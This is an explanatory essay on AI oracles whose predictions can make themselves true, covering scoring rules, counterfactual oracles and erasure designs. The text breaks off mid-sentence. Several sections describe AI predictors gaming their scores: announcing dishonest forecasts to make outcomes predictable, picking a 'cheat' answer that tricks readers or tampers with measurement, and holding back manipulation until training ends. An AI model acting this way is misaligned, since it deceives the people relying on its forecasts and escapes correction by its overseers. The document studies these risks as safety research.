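# Oracles built to have no influence on what they predict, and the coordination they give up

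## What does it mean for a prediction to make itself true?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. Researchers became interested in oracles because such a system might be very capable yet easier to keep in line with human aims than one that acts for itself. But an oracle can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it predicts a rise, people buy and prices go up, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and prices go down. Either forecast would come true because the oracle made it.

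Several proposed designs aim to keep an oracle from exploiting the way a prediction can make itself true. Some have the oracle answer as if nobody will read the answer, and others train it so that the effects of its answers never raise or lower its score. Such designs may give up some coordination, because a forecast that comes true when people believe it can also help them coordinate. Researchers still disagree about how large that loss is and whether the added safety justifies it.

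### Reaction functions and the baseline

Most predictions in the natural sciences do not affect what they predict. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that Halley's comet keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers say about its return. A performative prediction changes the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of the field, gives two everyday examples. A video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip puts it where the visitor is more likely to click on it, which helps make the prediction true. A traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

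The reaction function describes this dependence. For each forecast *p*, it gives the outcome *g*(*p*) that follows once people have read *p* and reacted. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still correct after that reaction, which is the condition

*p* = *g*(*p*).

Mathematicians call a value that satisfies such an equation a fixed point of *g*. For the comet, *g* is constant because every forecast leads to the same outcome, so exactly one forecast is self-consistent. For the stock market, *g* rises with *p*, and the equation may have several solutions. When the oracle gives a probability, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) writes the condition as P(*B* | *A*, answer = *p*) = *p*, where *B* is the event in question and *A* is whatever the questioner takes as given. The left-hand side is *g*(*p*), the chance of *B* once the oracle has answered *p*.

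The baseline is what would happen if nobody read any forecast. It need not be self-consistent, because publishing it can change the outcome. Suppose that without a forecast, a road would be full on 80 per cent of mornings. If a service publishes that figure, some commuters avoid the road, and it is full less often than predicted, even though the figure was correct for a world without the announcement.

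An oracle also has to estimate *g*. Discussions of AI oracles therefore often define the fixed point in terms of the system's own beliefs. For example, the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* defines it as a prediction equal to what the model believes about the world after making that prediction. An oracle with a poor model of its readers can meet that condition and still be wrong. The error is also hard to correct from experience because, as Heitzig points out, we only see what happens after the answer the oracle actually gave, and have to guess what would have followed other answers.

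### The debate of 1928 to 1954

Economists and sociologists argued about such forecasts long before anyone proposed an AI oracle. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, maintained that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that a widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). He likened the forecaster and the public to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, each trying to guess what the other will guess. Merton described the opposite case in 1948 and named it the self-fulfilling prophecy. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about the effect of election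 forecasts on voters, answered the claim of impossibility with a proof. They showed that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within bounds and the reaction function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

To prove this for a single number, suppose the forecast *p* and the outcome *g*(*p*) are both shares between 0 and 1. The difference *g*(*p*) − *p* cannot be negative at *p* = 0, because no outcome lies below 0, and it cannot be positive at *p* = 1, because no outcome lies above 1. If *g* has no jumps, the difference must therefore be zero at some *p* from 0 to 1, where *p* = *g*(*p*). Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

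The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't guarantee that a forecaster can find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know every equation of the market, including how far suppliers will believe the forecast. A half-believed forecast has a different reaction function from a fully believed one, and so a different fixed point. The theorem also assumes that reactions are continuous, and *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel among those who think real social reactions are rarely so smooth. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

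Some events have no self-consistent forecast. Suppose every driver takes a road if the announced chance of a jam is one half or less, and avoids it otherwise. Any announcement up to one half then produces a certain jam and any higher one produces an empty road, so no single number is correct. Perdomo (2025) showed in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can get round this by randomising. If the service announces a figure just below one half on some days and just above it on others, in equal proportion and at random, the road jams on half the days and the announcements average about one half. Perdomo proved that a forecaster can always find such forecasts efficiently by publishing forecasts and observing the results, however abruptly people react, provided that outcomes stay within a bounded range. These forecasts are correct in the weak sense that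 their errors average out to nearly zero under a list of tests drawn up beforehand. Perdomo gives examples in which a forecaster passes every such test while explaining none of the variation in outcomes, much as a daily forecast of "about one half" gives commuters little idea of which days the road will jam.

When people's reactions reinforce a forecast, the problem is usually that more than one forecast would be correct. The 1954 theorem puts no upper limit on the number of fixed points, and Heitzig sees having several as a bigger problem for self-consistency than whether one exists. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. If the announced probability is 0.1 or 0.9, their reaction makes it correct. An announcement of 0.8 would also be correct, but it is unstable. Near 0.8, a change in the forecast changes the outcome by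 a larger amount, so a small error in the announcement sends the outcome towards 0.1 or 0.9.

### An illustration: 100 firms and a shared standard

In this invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, each of 100 firms can adopt a shared technical standard. Adoption costs a firm 4, and each adopter gains 0.1 for every firm that adopts, including itself. With *n* adopters, each nets 0.1*n* − 4, and together they net *n*(0.1*n* − 4). Firms that don't adopt gain nothing and pay nothing. Adopters break even when *n* is 40.

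Ten of the firms have signed contracts to adopt. Five will never adopt. The other 85 adopt only if they expect more than 40 adopters in total. An oracle publishes a forecast of the number of adopters, and the 85 firms believe it. The reaction function *g*(*p*) is therefore 10 for any forecast up to 40 and 95 for any forecast above 40. If they read no forecast, the 85 firms expect only the ten contracted firms to adopt, so the baseline is 10.

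| Forecast that the firms read | Firms that adopt | Does the forecast come true? | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 10 | – | −30 |
| 10 | 10 | Yes | −30 |
| 30 | 10 | No | −30 |
| 60 | 95 | No | 522.5 |
| 95 | 95 | Yes | 522.5 |

Only forecasts of 10 and 95 are self-consistent. The theorem of 1954 guarantees a correct public forecast when the reaction function is continuous. This function jumps at 40, so the theorem does not apply, but two correct forecasts exist anyway. In both cases the free firms are also in equilibrium, meaning that none would gain by changing its own choice alone. With 95 adopters, a firm that dropped out would lose 5.5, and with 10, a firm that joined by itself would pay 4 to receive 1.1.

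The 85 firms are what Palacio-Vera calls "trackers", actors who do what they expect others to do. He finds that in a group of only trackers, a fully believed forecaster can make a correct public forecast even when a correct private one, which nobody hears, is impossible. In this example, a forecaster with no idea what the firms would do without a forecast could still publish 95 and be right.

It is less clear whether 95 counts as a self-fulfilling prophecy in the original sense. Merton reserved the term for beliefs that start out false, as a forecast of 95 does when measured against the baseline of 10. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2011) replaces this condition with a test of whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome, which the firms pass. But he also requires that at least some of those involved mistake the cause and suppose that the belief merely reflected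 the facts. This excludes conventions such as driving on the left in Britain, where drivers know that they keep left because everyone else does. Firms that understood why the forecast of 95 came true would be closer to those drivers than to Merton's depositors. Writers on oracles mostly drop this second requirement and call any self-consistent forecast self-fulfilling if a different forecast would have led to a different outcome.

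The misunderstanding that Biggs describes still matters in practice, because it cannot be detected from a record of accurate forecasts. In situations like this one, an oracle that always published 10 would have a perfect score, and so would one that always published 95.

### Removing the incentive, the effect or the choice

Proposals to "remove self-fulfilment" from an oracle can mean removing its incentive to cause outcomes, the effect of its answers on the world, or its choice among answers that would come true if given.

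Removing the incentive means making sure that nothing in the oracle's training or scoring rewards it for the effects of its answers. A counterfactual oracle, for instance, earns reward only in erasure events, which are random occasions when its designers hide the answer from everyone and only score it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a different method for their "Scientist AI". They train a network, the Predictor, so that training never favours one version over another because of what its published answers would cause. They call the Predictor "disinterested", meaning that it has no stake in how things turn out. They claim no more than this, since published answers still change the world, and the design relies on the Predictor to forecast those changes accurately.

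Most designs remove the incentive to influence the outcome but leave the prediction's effect on it. An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) shows that this effect can occur without any incentive. In each of five rounds, 201 participants could take one box or two. The first box always held 1 dollar. The second held 3 dollars if a supposed AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The "AI" computed nothing, and its prediction was always "one box" for half the participants and "two boxes" for the rest. Participants learned the prediction only after choosing. Over the five rounds, its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent, because people who repeatedly saw the prediction "two boxes" increasingly took two. The predictions also determined the money in the second box, so part of this rise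 may be ordinary learning from disappointing payoffs, and a forecast that people read before they act could work differently. But the system had no goal or scoring rule that could have caused the change.

Removing the forecast's effect is more drastic. If the oracle's owners keep the forecast secret, the 85 firms do what they would have done anyway, and the total stays at −30. Heitzig objects that this defeats the purpose, since people consult an oracle to be "informed, and hence moved" by the answer.

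He proposes removing the oracle's choice but keeping its influence. In his scheme, the oracle reports a credal set, which is a set of probabilities instead of a single number, and a rule fixed in advance determines which set. Bengio and colleagues also keep this choice away from their Predictor. When there are several self-consistent forecasts, the Scaffold, the ordinary code that controls which answers go out, must choose among them using explicit criteria that people can audit. Even an oracle with no stake in the result needs such a rule, because when it looks for a self-consistent forecast for the 100 firms, it still finds two. If nobody has decided how to choose between them, an accident of the software will determine the choice, and 552.5 in total payoff depends on which forecast is chosen.

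## What goes wrong when a predictor can choose among answers that would come true?

When several forecasts would come true, the way developers score the oracle may determine which one it gives. Developers usually use a proper scoring rule, which gives the oracle its best expected score for reporting what it believes, as long as the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Once people react to the forecast, the same rule also rewards the oracle for making the world easier to predict. The argument for removing an oracle's influence starts from this side effect.

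### How an accuracy score rewards predictable outcomes

Take an event that either happens (*y* = 1) or doesn't (*y* = 0). The quadratic score, one of the standard proper rules, gives a forecast *p* the score 1 − (*p* − *y*)². If the true chance of the event is *q*, the expected score works out as

1 − (*p* − *q*)² − *q*(1 − *q*).

The first deduction, (*p* − *q*)², penalizes misreporting. The second, *q*(1 − *q*), depends only on how uncertain the event is. It is largest when *q* is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to. A forecaster with no influence cannot change the second deduction, so it does best by reporting *p* = *q*. If people react to the forecast, *q* becomes *g*(*p*), and the forecast affects both deductions.

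Suppose that forecasts of 0.5 and 0.99 would both come true, so the first deduction is zero for each. The expected score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 for the forecast of 0.5 and 1 − 0.0099 = 0.9901 for the forecast of 0.99. An oracle that maximises its expected score therefore announces 0.99, whether the event is a bank's recovery or its collapse. If a forecast of 0.01 would also come true, its expected score would also be 0.9901, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer 0.99 to 0.01.

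In the example of the 100 firms, the forecasts of 10 and 95 are both exactly right, so they score equally on accuracy. A little uncertainty gives the low forecast the better score. Suppose each of the 85 free firms has a one-in-ten chance of finding, at no cost, that it cannot adopt the standard. A high forecast then leads to 86.5 adopters on average, give or take about 3, while a low forecast still leads to exactly 10. If the oracle's loss is the square of its error, its expected loss is 7.65 with the high forecast and zero with the low one. It therefore announces 10, and the firms end up with a total of −30 instead of the roughly 403 they could have had on average.

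Rubi and Johannes point out that human life is fairly chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under the control of a hostile AI.

Designers could try to steer the oracle towards good outcomes by adding a fixed bonus to its score whenever a good event happens. Where the oracle has no influence, the bonus would not make it less honest, because it could not change its chance of getting the bonus. Where the oracle does have influence, a bonus of 1 would raise the expected score for forecasting 0.99 to 1.9801, and for forecasting 0.01 only to 1.0001. But the designers would have to specify which outcomes they value, and how much, for every question they ask. Rubi and Johannes object that this brings back the problem of giving an AI the right goals, which people hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

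### The best-scoring forecast is usually dishonest

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed that an oracle may give a forecast that would not come true, even when it could choose one that would. They consider an expert, human or AI, whose beliefs about the outcome depend on the forecast it gives. The expert knows this reaction function, but the people asking do not. A forecast counts as honest if it is self-consistent, meaning that it matches what the expert would believe after giving it. The expert gives whichever forecast has the highest expected score.

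Their example is a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. When it publishes a probability *p*, readers' reactions make the actual probability *g*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9), so forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent. Under the quadratic score, these and two other forecasts compare as follows.

| Forecast chance of a run | Actual chance once people have read it | Self-consistent? | Expected score |
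|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | No | 0.922 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.910 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.760 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | Yes | 0.910 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | No | 0.946 |

Among the honest forecasts, the middle one scores worst. A scoring rule is strictly proper if honesty is the only best policy when forecasts have no effect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any such rule, the best-scoring honest forecast of an event with two possible outcomes is always the highest or the lowest one available. But the best-scoring forecast in the table is dishonest. The AI announces that a run is certain, which slightly overstates the danger but raises the real chance to 94.6 per cent, and the gain in predictability outweighs the penalty for the error.

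The problem remains even when only one honest (self-consistent) forecast exists. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a reaction function for which that probability is the only honest forecast but another forecast scores higher. This can happen even when the true chance always moves by less than the forecast does. Suppose a forecast of *p* makes the true chance *g*(*p*) = 0.8 + 0.25(*p* − 0.8). The only honest forecast is 0.8, with an expected score of 0.84. A forecast of 0.95 raises the true chance to 0.8375. It loses about 0.013 for being wrong, but the deduction for uncertainty falls from 0.16 to about 0.136, so its expected score is about 0.851.

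Such cases are typical. If a smooth reaction function is picked at random, then under fairly weak conditions the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is also honest, leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0 or 1. The quadratic score shows why. Slightly exaggerating an honest forecast brings only a tiny penalty, because the penalty is the square of the exaggeration. But it changes how uncertain the event is by an amount roughly proportional to the exaggeration. Some exaggeration therefore improves the expected score, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the honest forecast is 0.5, where a small change in the probability barely affects the uncertainty.

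The more strongly people react to a forecast, the more dishonest it can get. With two outcomes and the quadratic score, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most half the steepest slope of the reaction function. The slope in the last example is 0.25, so the limit is 0.125, and the actual gap is 0.1125. Under the logarithmic score, which corresponds to the loss that developers use to train language models, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope. The best-scoring forecast therefore stays close to the truth when few people heed the oracle, but it can be much further off when a whole market follows it.

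Oesterheld and colleagues also asked whether a better scoring rule could remove the dishonesty. For events with two outcomes, one nearly can. If there is a limit on how strongly people react to the forecast, then for any margin of error, some proper scoring rule keeps the best-scoring forecast within that margin of the truth. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously from one probability to another. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half, and they prove that every rule that guarantees a small error has such uneven stakes. Such a rule would also still favour some honest forecasts over others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can reduce the error below a level that grows with the oracle's influence.

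In a simulation of 1,000 random straight-line reaction functions for events with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was found for 948. The average straight-line distance between the forecast and the truth, each a list of five probabilities, was 0.10. These are toy models, and nobody knows how closely real audiences resemble them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) shows that the classical proper rules generally fail to elicit correct forecasts even if the forecaster conditions on observed facts that cut the link between forecast and outcome.

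*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case in which the dishonest forecast would lead to more deaths. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent risk without the extra care and a 20 per cent risk with it. No forecast is self-consistent, because any forecast over 70 per cent lowers the risk to 20 per cent, and any other forecast leaves it at 90 per cent. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70 per cent, at which the unit withholds the extra care and 90 per cent of these patients die. Its expected quadratic score is 0.87, while any forecast that would trigger the extra care scores less than 0.6.

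### Armstrong's model of self-confirming predictions

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who had earlier helped propose the counterfactual oracle, simulated several oracles in the same setting, where the prediction affects the outcome. Each oracle announces a number *x* between −5 and 5, and the outcome is a number *y* whose average and spread both depend on *x*. The oracle's loss is (*x* − *y*)². The average of *y* equals *x* at two announcements, −2 and 4, but the outcome is much noisier at 4, where the expected loss is 16, than at −2, where it is 1. Armstrong also included a very narrow range around 2.5 where the loss is zero, to represent an answer that earns a perfect score by tricking the reader or tampering with the measurement.

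The first oracle ignored its own effect on *y*. It started from a random guess and kept announcing the average of the outcomes it had seen. In 69.3 per cent of 1,000 runs it settled at 4, the noisier of the two self-consistent answers. In the rest it drifted to −5, the lowest number it could announce, and was wrong by 3 every time from then on. It never settled at −2, the other self-consistent answer, because that fixed point is unstable. Its average loss was higher at the end than while it was learning.

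Another oracle did take its effect into account. It tried each of the 11 whole numbers in the range many times, then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. It ended at −2 in about half the runs and at −3 in the other half, with a loss of 1 either way. When Armstrong let the same method try 101 numbers, in steps of 0.1, it found the cheat at 2.5 and announced only that number afterwards.

Armstrong drew the curve to produce these behaviours, so the model shows that they can happen, but not how often they would. It still separates two dangers. The oracle with 101 options did harm because it searched for a low loss and had enough answers to search through. The oracle that ignored its effects ended up, without aiming for any outcome, at one that nobody had chosen and that depended on the shape of the curve and where the oracle started.

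### How the incentive could arise without design

The arguments about scoring assume an oracle that picks its forecasts for their expected score. Hudson lists several ways this could arise without developers deliberately building it in. A network might learn to search internally, comparing possible answers by the score each would bring. A network trained on historical records, which its forecasts could not affect, might keep maximising its score once its forecasts do affect outcomes. Developers might also build powerful models by some method other than gradient descent, the standard technique of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its error. Or people or markets might select among finished models by how accurate they turn out to be.

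Selection is the route with the most direct experimental evidence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) presents a minimal test for it. A learner predicts two numbers at each step, and both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step. The learner then gives up accuracy now to make a later prediction trivial. Learners trained by gradient descent alone almost never did this.

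The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, the procedure replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best performers and makes small random changes to the copies' training settings. It still judged learners by accuracy, but those in large populations now often made the manipulative prediction. Shorter intervals between selections made this more common. No learner had to plan ahead, because those that happened to make their own later predictions easier scored better, and the procedure copied them.

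In a second test, the learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should never have cooperated. Plain gradient-based learners passed this test too, and population-based training again often produced failures. But Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, failed in three of five runs even without selection between learners, cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, cooperation coincided with high rewards in its experience. So even an algorithm set to maximize only its immediate reward can end up exploiting its effect on the future.

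Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which kind of article a user will click. Showing an article raised the user's interest in that topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Over time the audience usually shrank to a single type of user, with or without population-based training. The extra change in interests appeared only with recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, which suggests that better predictors are more prone to causing it.

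To remedy this, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier manipulation. This brought manipulation close to normal levels in the two small tests but did not work in the recommender. Bengio and colleagues write that the same danger would arise in their own field if developers chose among saved versions of a network by comparing the versions' errors after release, because this would create pressure to steer the world.

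All of these experiments used very small models in artificial settings, as did Hudson's test of a remedy in which forecasters compete for accuracy. As of December 2026, no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether language models shift their forecasts to make outcomes more predictable.

### The reply that a predictor only learns to predict

Many researchers doubt that ordinary training would produce an oracle of this kind. Developers usually fit a predictor to past observations and then apply it to new ones. The past is fixed, so no forecast made during training can improve its score by changing the outcome. In support of this view, the learners that Krueger and colleagues trained by gradient descent alone passed both tests, even though manipulation would have improved their scores.

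Rubi and Johannes show that the reply does not settle how a model will choose once its forecasts can affect outcomes. If the training data contain no case in which a forecast changed the outcome, they cannot distinguish a model that reports its honest probabilities from one that maximises its expected score. The two give identical answers throughout training and differ only afterwards. Suppose a forecast of 80 per cent and a forecast of 30 per cent would both come true. A score-maximiser picks 80 per cent, because its expected quadratic score is 0.84, against 0.79 for 30 per cent. Honest reporting allows either forecast, so something else must determine which one an honest model gives.

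They see some reason to expect training to produce the honest reporter. Both models must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must then do extra calculations that bring no benefit during training. If training favours simpler solutions, it should favour honest reporting. This is plausible, but it rests on an assumption about which solutions are simple for large networks, and nobody has tested it on this question.

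A related dispute concerns a model that comes to pursue accuracy as a goal in the world. Sceptics argue that such a model would be clumsy at first. It would sometimes try to influence events during training, which would make its forecasts worse, and gradient descent would correct the tendency. Their opponents answer that a model capable enough to recognise training could predict honestly and hold off on influencing events until training ended, leaving no such errors to correct. The two sides disagree about whether a model could become that capable without first making attempts that showed up as errors.

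The reply also depends on what developers do after release. It is strongest if they train a predictor once on fixed data and never compare it with rivals on live results. If they keep whichever version predicts best in use, they are doing by hand what the outer loop did in Krueger's experiment, even if each version came from ordinary training.

Even if the reply is right, it only removes the pull towards predictable outcomes. Stop-gradient training and similar methods fit each forecast to the outcome as if the forecast had not affected it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such methods can lead to honest forecasts without favouring the predictable ones. Which honest forecast they reach then depends on the starting point. If a predictor for the 100 firms were first trained on years without any forecast, it would start by publishing 10. Ten firms would then adopt, so there would be no error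 to correct and it would keep publishing 10.

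## How does an oracle learn to answer as if nobody will read it?

Training on past data doesn't determine how an oracle will behave once people act on its forecasts. A counterfactual oracle learns from the questions people ask it, but only when nobody reads its answer.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) sets out the design under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and seeks the highest reward it can get. At least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, which would bring it the maximum reward, so it gives that answer. If the designers switched it off before anyone read its answer, it would gain nothing from manipulating its readers, but it would also have no reason to answer well.

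The designers reward the oracle only for answers that nobody reads. They ask about a quantity *F* that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months, and the oracle gives an answer *o*. A random draw then decides whether an erasure event *E* occurs. Usually it does not, and the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. If *E* does occur, nobody ever sees *o*. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of *F*, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer was.

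### Why the best answer is the baseline

Let *I* be 1 if erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and let *S* be a proper scoring rule. The oracle's reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*).

Its expected reward is therefore the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot change the probability of erasure, so it does best by maximising the expected score given erasure. Since nobody reads *o* in that case, *F* does not depend on *o*. Proper scoring rules reward honesty under exactly this condition, so the best answer is

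*o* = 𝔼(*F* | *E*),

the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the answer. This is the baseline.

The quadratic score −(*F* − *o*)² shows what has changed. Given erasure, its expected value is

−(𝔼(*F* | *E*) − *o*)² − Var(*F* | *E*).

The variance at the end is the deduction for uncertainty. An oracle with readers can reduce it through its choice of forecast, but here it is the same for every answer, so the oracle gains nothing by trying.

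A counterfactual oracle answers 10 when asked about the 100 firms. For the road that would be full on 80 per cent of mornings without a forecast, it answers 80 per cent, even though publishing that figure makes it wrong.

The design depends on a draw that the oracle cannot predict. Paul Christiano describes the same procedure in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* and calls it counterfactual oversight. The draw comes after the system has answered, so the system cannot distinguish the cases that count for training from the cases that people will use. If it behaves well in the training cases, it must also behave well in the others. This guarantee covers the answers but not what happens after people read them, because nobody reads the answers in the training cases.

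*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains that, in machine-learning terms, an erasure means the current question has become a training example. The oracle keeps learning while in use, so it can adjust as the world changes, although it may perform badly until it has. Learning is slow, however. If one answer in twenty is erased, the oracle needs about 10,000 questions to collect 500 training examples, and people get no answer to those 500 questions.

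### An experiment with 26 fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company number *i* makes a profit of 26 − *i*, so the profits run from 25 down to 0. If people do read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70 per cent of the baseline plus 60 per cent of the forecast. For a company with baseline *b*, the reaction function is

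*g*(*p*) = 0.7*b* + 0.6*p*.

The network received feedback only from erasure events. It learned the baselines, and its error in those events fell to zero. For a company with a baseline of 6, it forecasts 6. When people read that forecast, the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast, which solves *p* = 4.2 + 0.6*p*, is 10.5.

For every company, when people read the oracle's forecast of *b*, the outcome is 1.3*b*, so the squared error is (0.3*b*)² = 0.09*b*². The average of *b*² over the whole numbers from 0 to 25 is 212.5, so the mean squared error on read answers is about 19.1. The typical error is therefore 4.4, compared with an average baseline profit of 12.5. This fits the curves that Armstrong and O'Rourke plotted, in which the error goes to zero on hidden answers but not on read ones.

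The forecasts still rank the companies correctly, because every profit ends up 1.3 times the forecast. A reader who knew the reaction function could also work out the true profit. But real reactions are rarely this regular, and readers usually don't know them.

The experiment shows that a network can learn baselines from hidden answers alone, but it does not test whether the design prevents manipulation. Each company had only one self-consistent forecast, so the network had no others to choose from, and a network of this size could not have planned to deceive anyone.

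### What people can ask

The automatic system must be able to score every answer without human help. It can do so for a share price. A prediction about whether a medical treatment will work is harder to score, because someone must test the treatment after an erasure for the oracle to learn whether it was right. Poor scoring of the answers nobody reads makes the answers people do read less reliable. The oracle also has to wait for its reward until the outcome is known, so a prediction about the climate in 100 years would take 100 years to score.

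Within these limits, the answers can be long and varied. Armstrong and O'Rourke contrast the design with a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which may choose only from a short list of safe answers. A counterfactual oracle can, for example, name the most likely of several outcomes and give its probability *o*. One suitable rule gives a score of 2*o* − *o*² if the named outcome happens and −*o*² if it doesn't. For an outcome with true probability *q*, the best report is *o* = *q*, with an expected score of *q*². If the possible outcomes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the most likely one. It cannot make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because nobody reads the answers that are scored.

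The method works only if people don't put the same question to another oracle after an erasure. Suppose they keep a backup oracle for such occasions, and each oracle's answer has a one-in-twenty chance of being erased. For the company with a baseline of 6, the backup answers 6, and if people read that answer, the profit rises to 7.8. When the main oracle's answer is erased, the average profit is therefore 0.95 × 7.8 + 0.05 × 6 = 7.71. If the main oracle anticipates this, it answers 7.71 instead of 6, the profit when nobody reads a forecast.

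This rule is hard to keep. Rubi and Johannes expect that operators will want an answer to every question, so they will ask again in different words or break the question into parts. The oracle then learns from cases in which its forecasts on the topic did reach people. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design partly solves this, because a single draw can cover many questions, with the scores added together. The operators would still have to recognise related questions before asking them.

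### Drawing, marking or imagining the erasure

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) analyses the design with diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An oracle can influence the world if arrows lead from its answer to the state of the world, and it may have an incentive to do so if arrows continue from there to its reward. An ordinary oracle has both the ability and the incentive. A counterfactual oracle never has both at once, because the random draw puts it in one of two modes, each of which removes one of these connections. In one mode, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so the state of the world does not affect the reward. In the other, the reward depends on the outcome but nobody reads the answer, so the answer does not affect the world.

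*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the same idea without a switch. Its diagram, called a twin network, contains two copies of the world that share the same background conditions. People read the answer in only one copy. The reward depends entirely on the other, so nothing the answer does to the actual world can affect the reward. This proof holds only if the diagram is accurate, and most objections to the design point to an arrow that the diagram leaves out.

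*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) adapts the design to an oracle that needs no reward and simply predicts the next item in a series of observations. When an erasure occurs, a special marker enters the record. The system always predicts the observation that would follow if the marker were present, whether or not it is. If no information leaks out, that observation has the same probability whatever the system predicts, so the prediction does not refer to itself.

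Armstrong adds that people could compare the predictions with and without the marker to see how far a forecast might manipulate them. For the company with a baseline of 6, the predictions would be 6 and 10.5, and the difference would show the forecast's influence. But the comparison can miss influence. For the 100 firms, a system might predict 10 in both cases, although a forecast of 95 would also come true and would change the behaviour of 85 of them.

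Real erasures deprive people of answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids this by making the erasures happen only in the oracle's model of the world. The oracle learns from observation how the real world works, and its designers then build an altered version of the model in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle finds the answer that best predicts events in the altered model and shows it to real people. People can read every answer, but the oracle has no real blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to some other question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. Without real erasures, nobody can check directly whether the oracle predicts the blank-screen world correctly.

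*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, proposes the even simpler method of asking the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that someone deletes its output immediately. This fails if the training data rule out the assumption. The assumption then has zero probability, so calculating the conditional probability requires dividing by zero, and any answer could pass as correct. As a safeguard, the paper proposes having a second copy of the system judge whether showing people the answer would cause harm. Random erasures avoid the division by zero because they sometimes happen and so have a positive probability.

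### Other oracles that still have readers

Hiding one oracle's answer may change little if people are reading another's. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as if nobody will see its own answer, but accounts for people seeing the other's. If one gives a forecast that would not come true, the other corrects for it, so they settle only at a self-consistent forecast.

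The 26 companies show how large this effect can be. Suppose two oracles forecast the profit of the company with a baseline of 6, each has its own one-in-twenty draw, and people react to whichever forecast they see. When one answer disappears, people still read the other 95 per cent of the time. If both oracles give the same answer *o*, then

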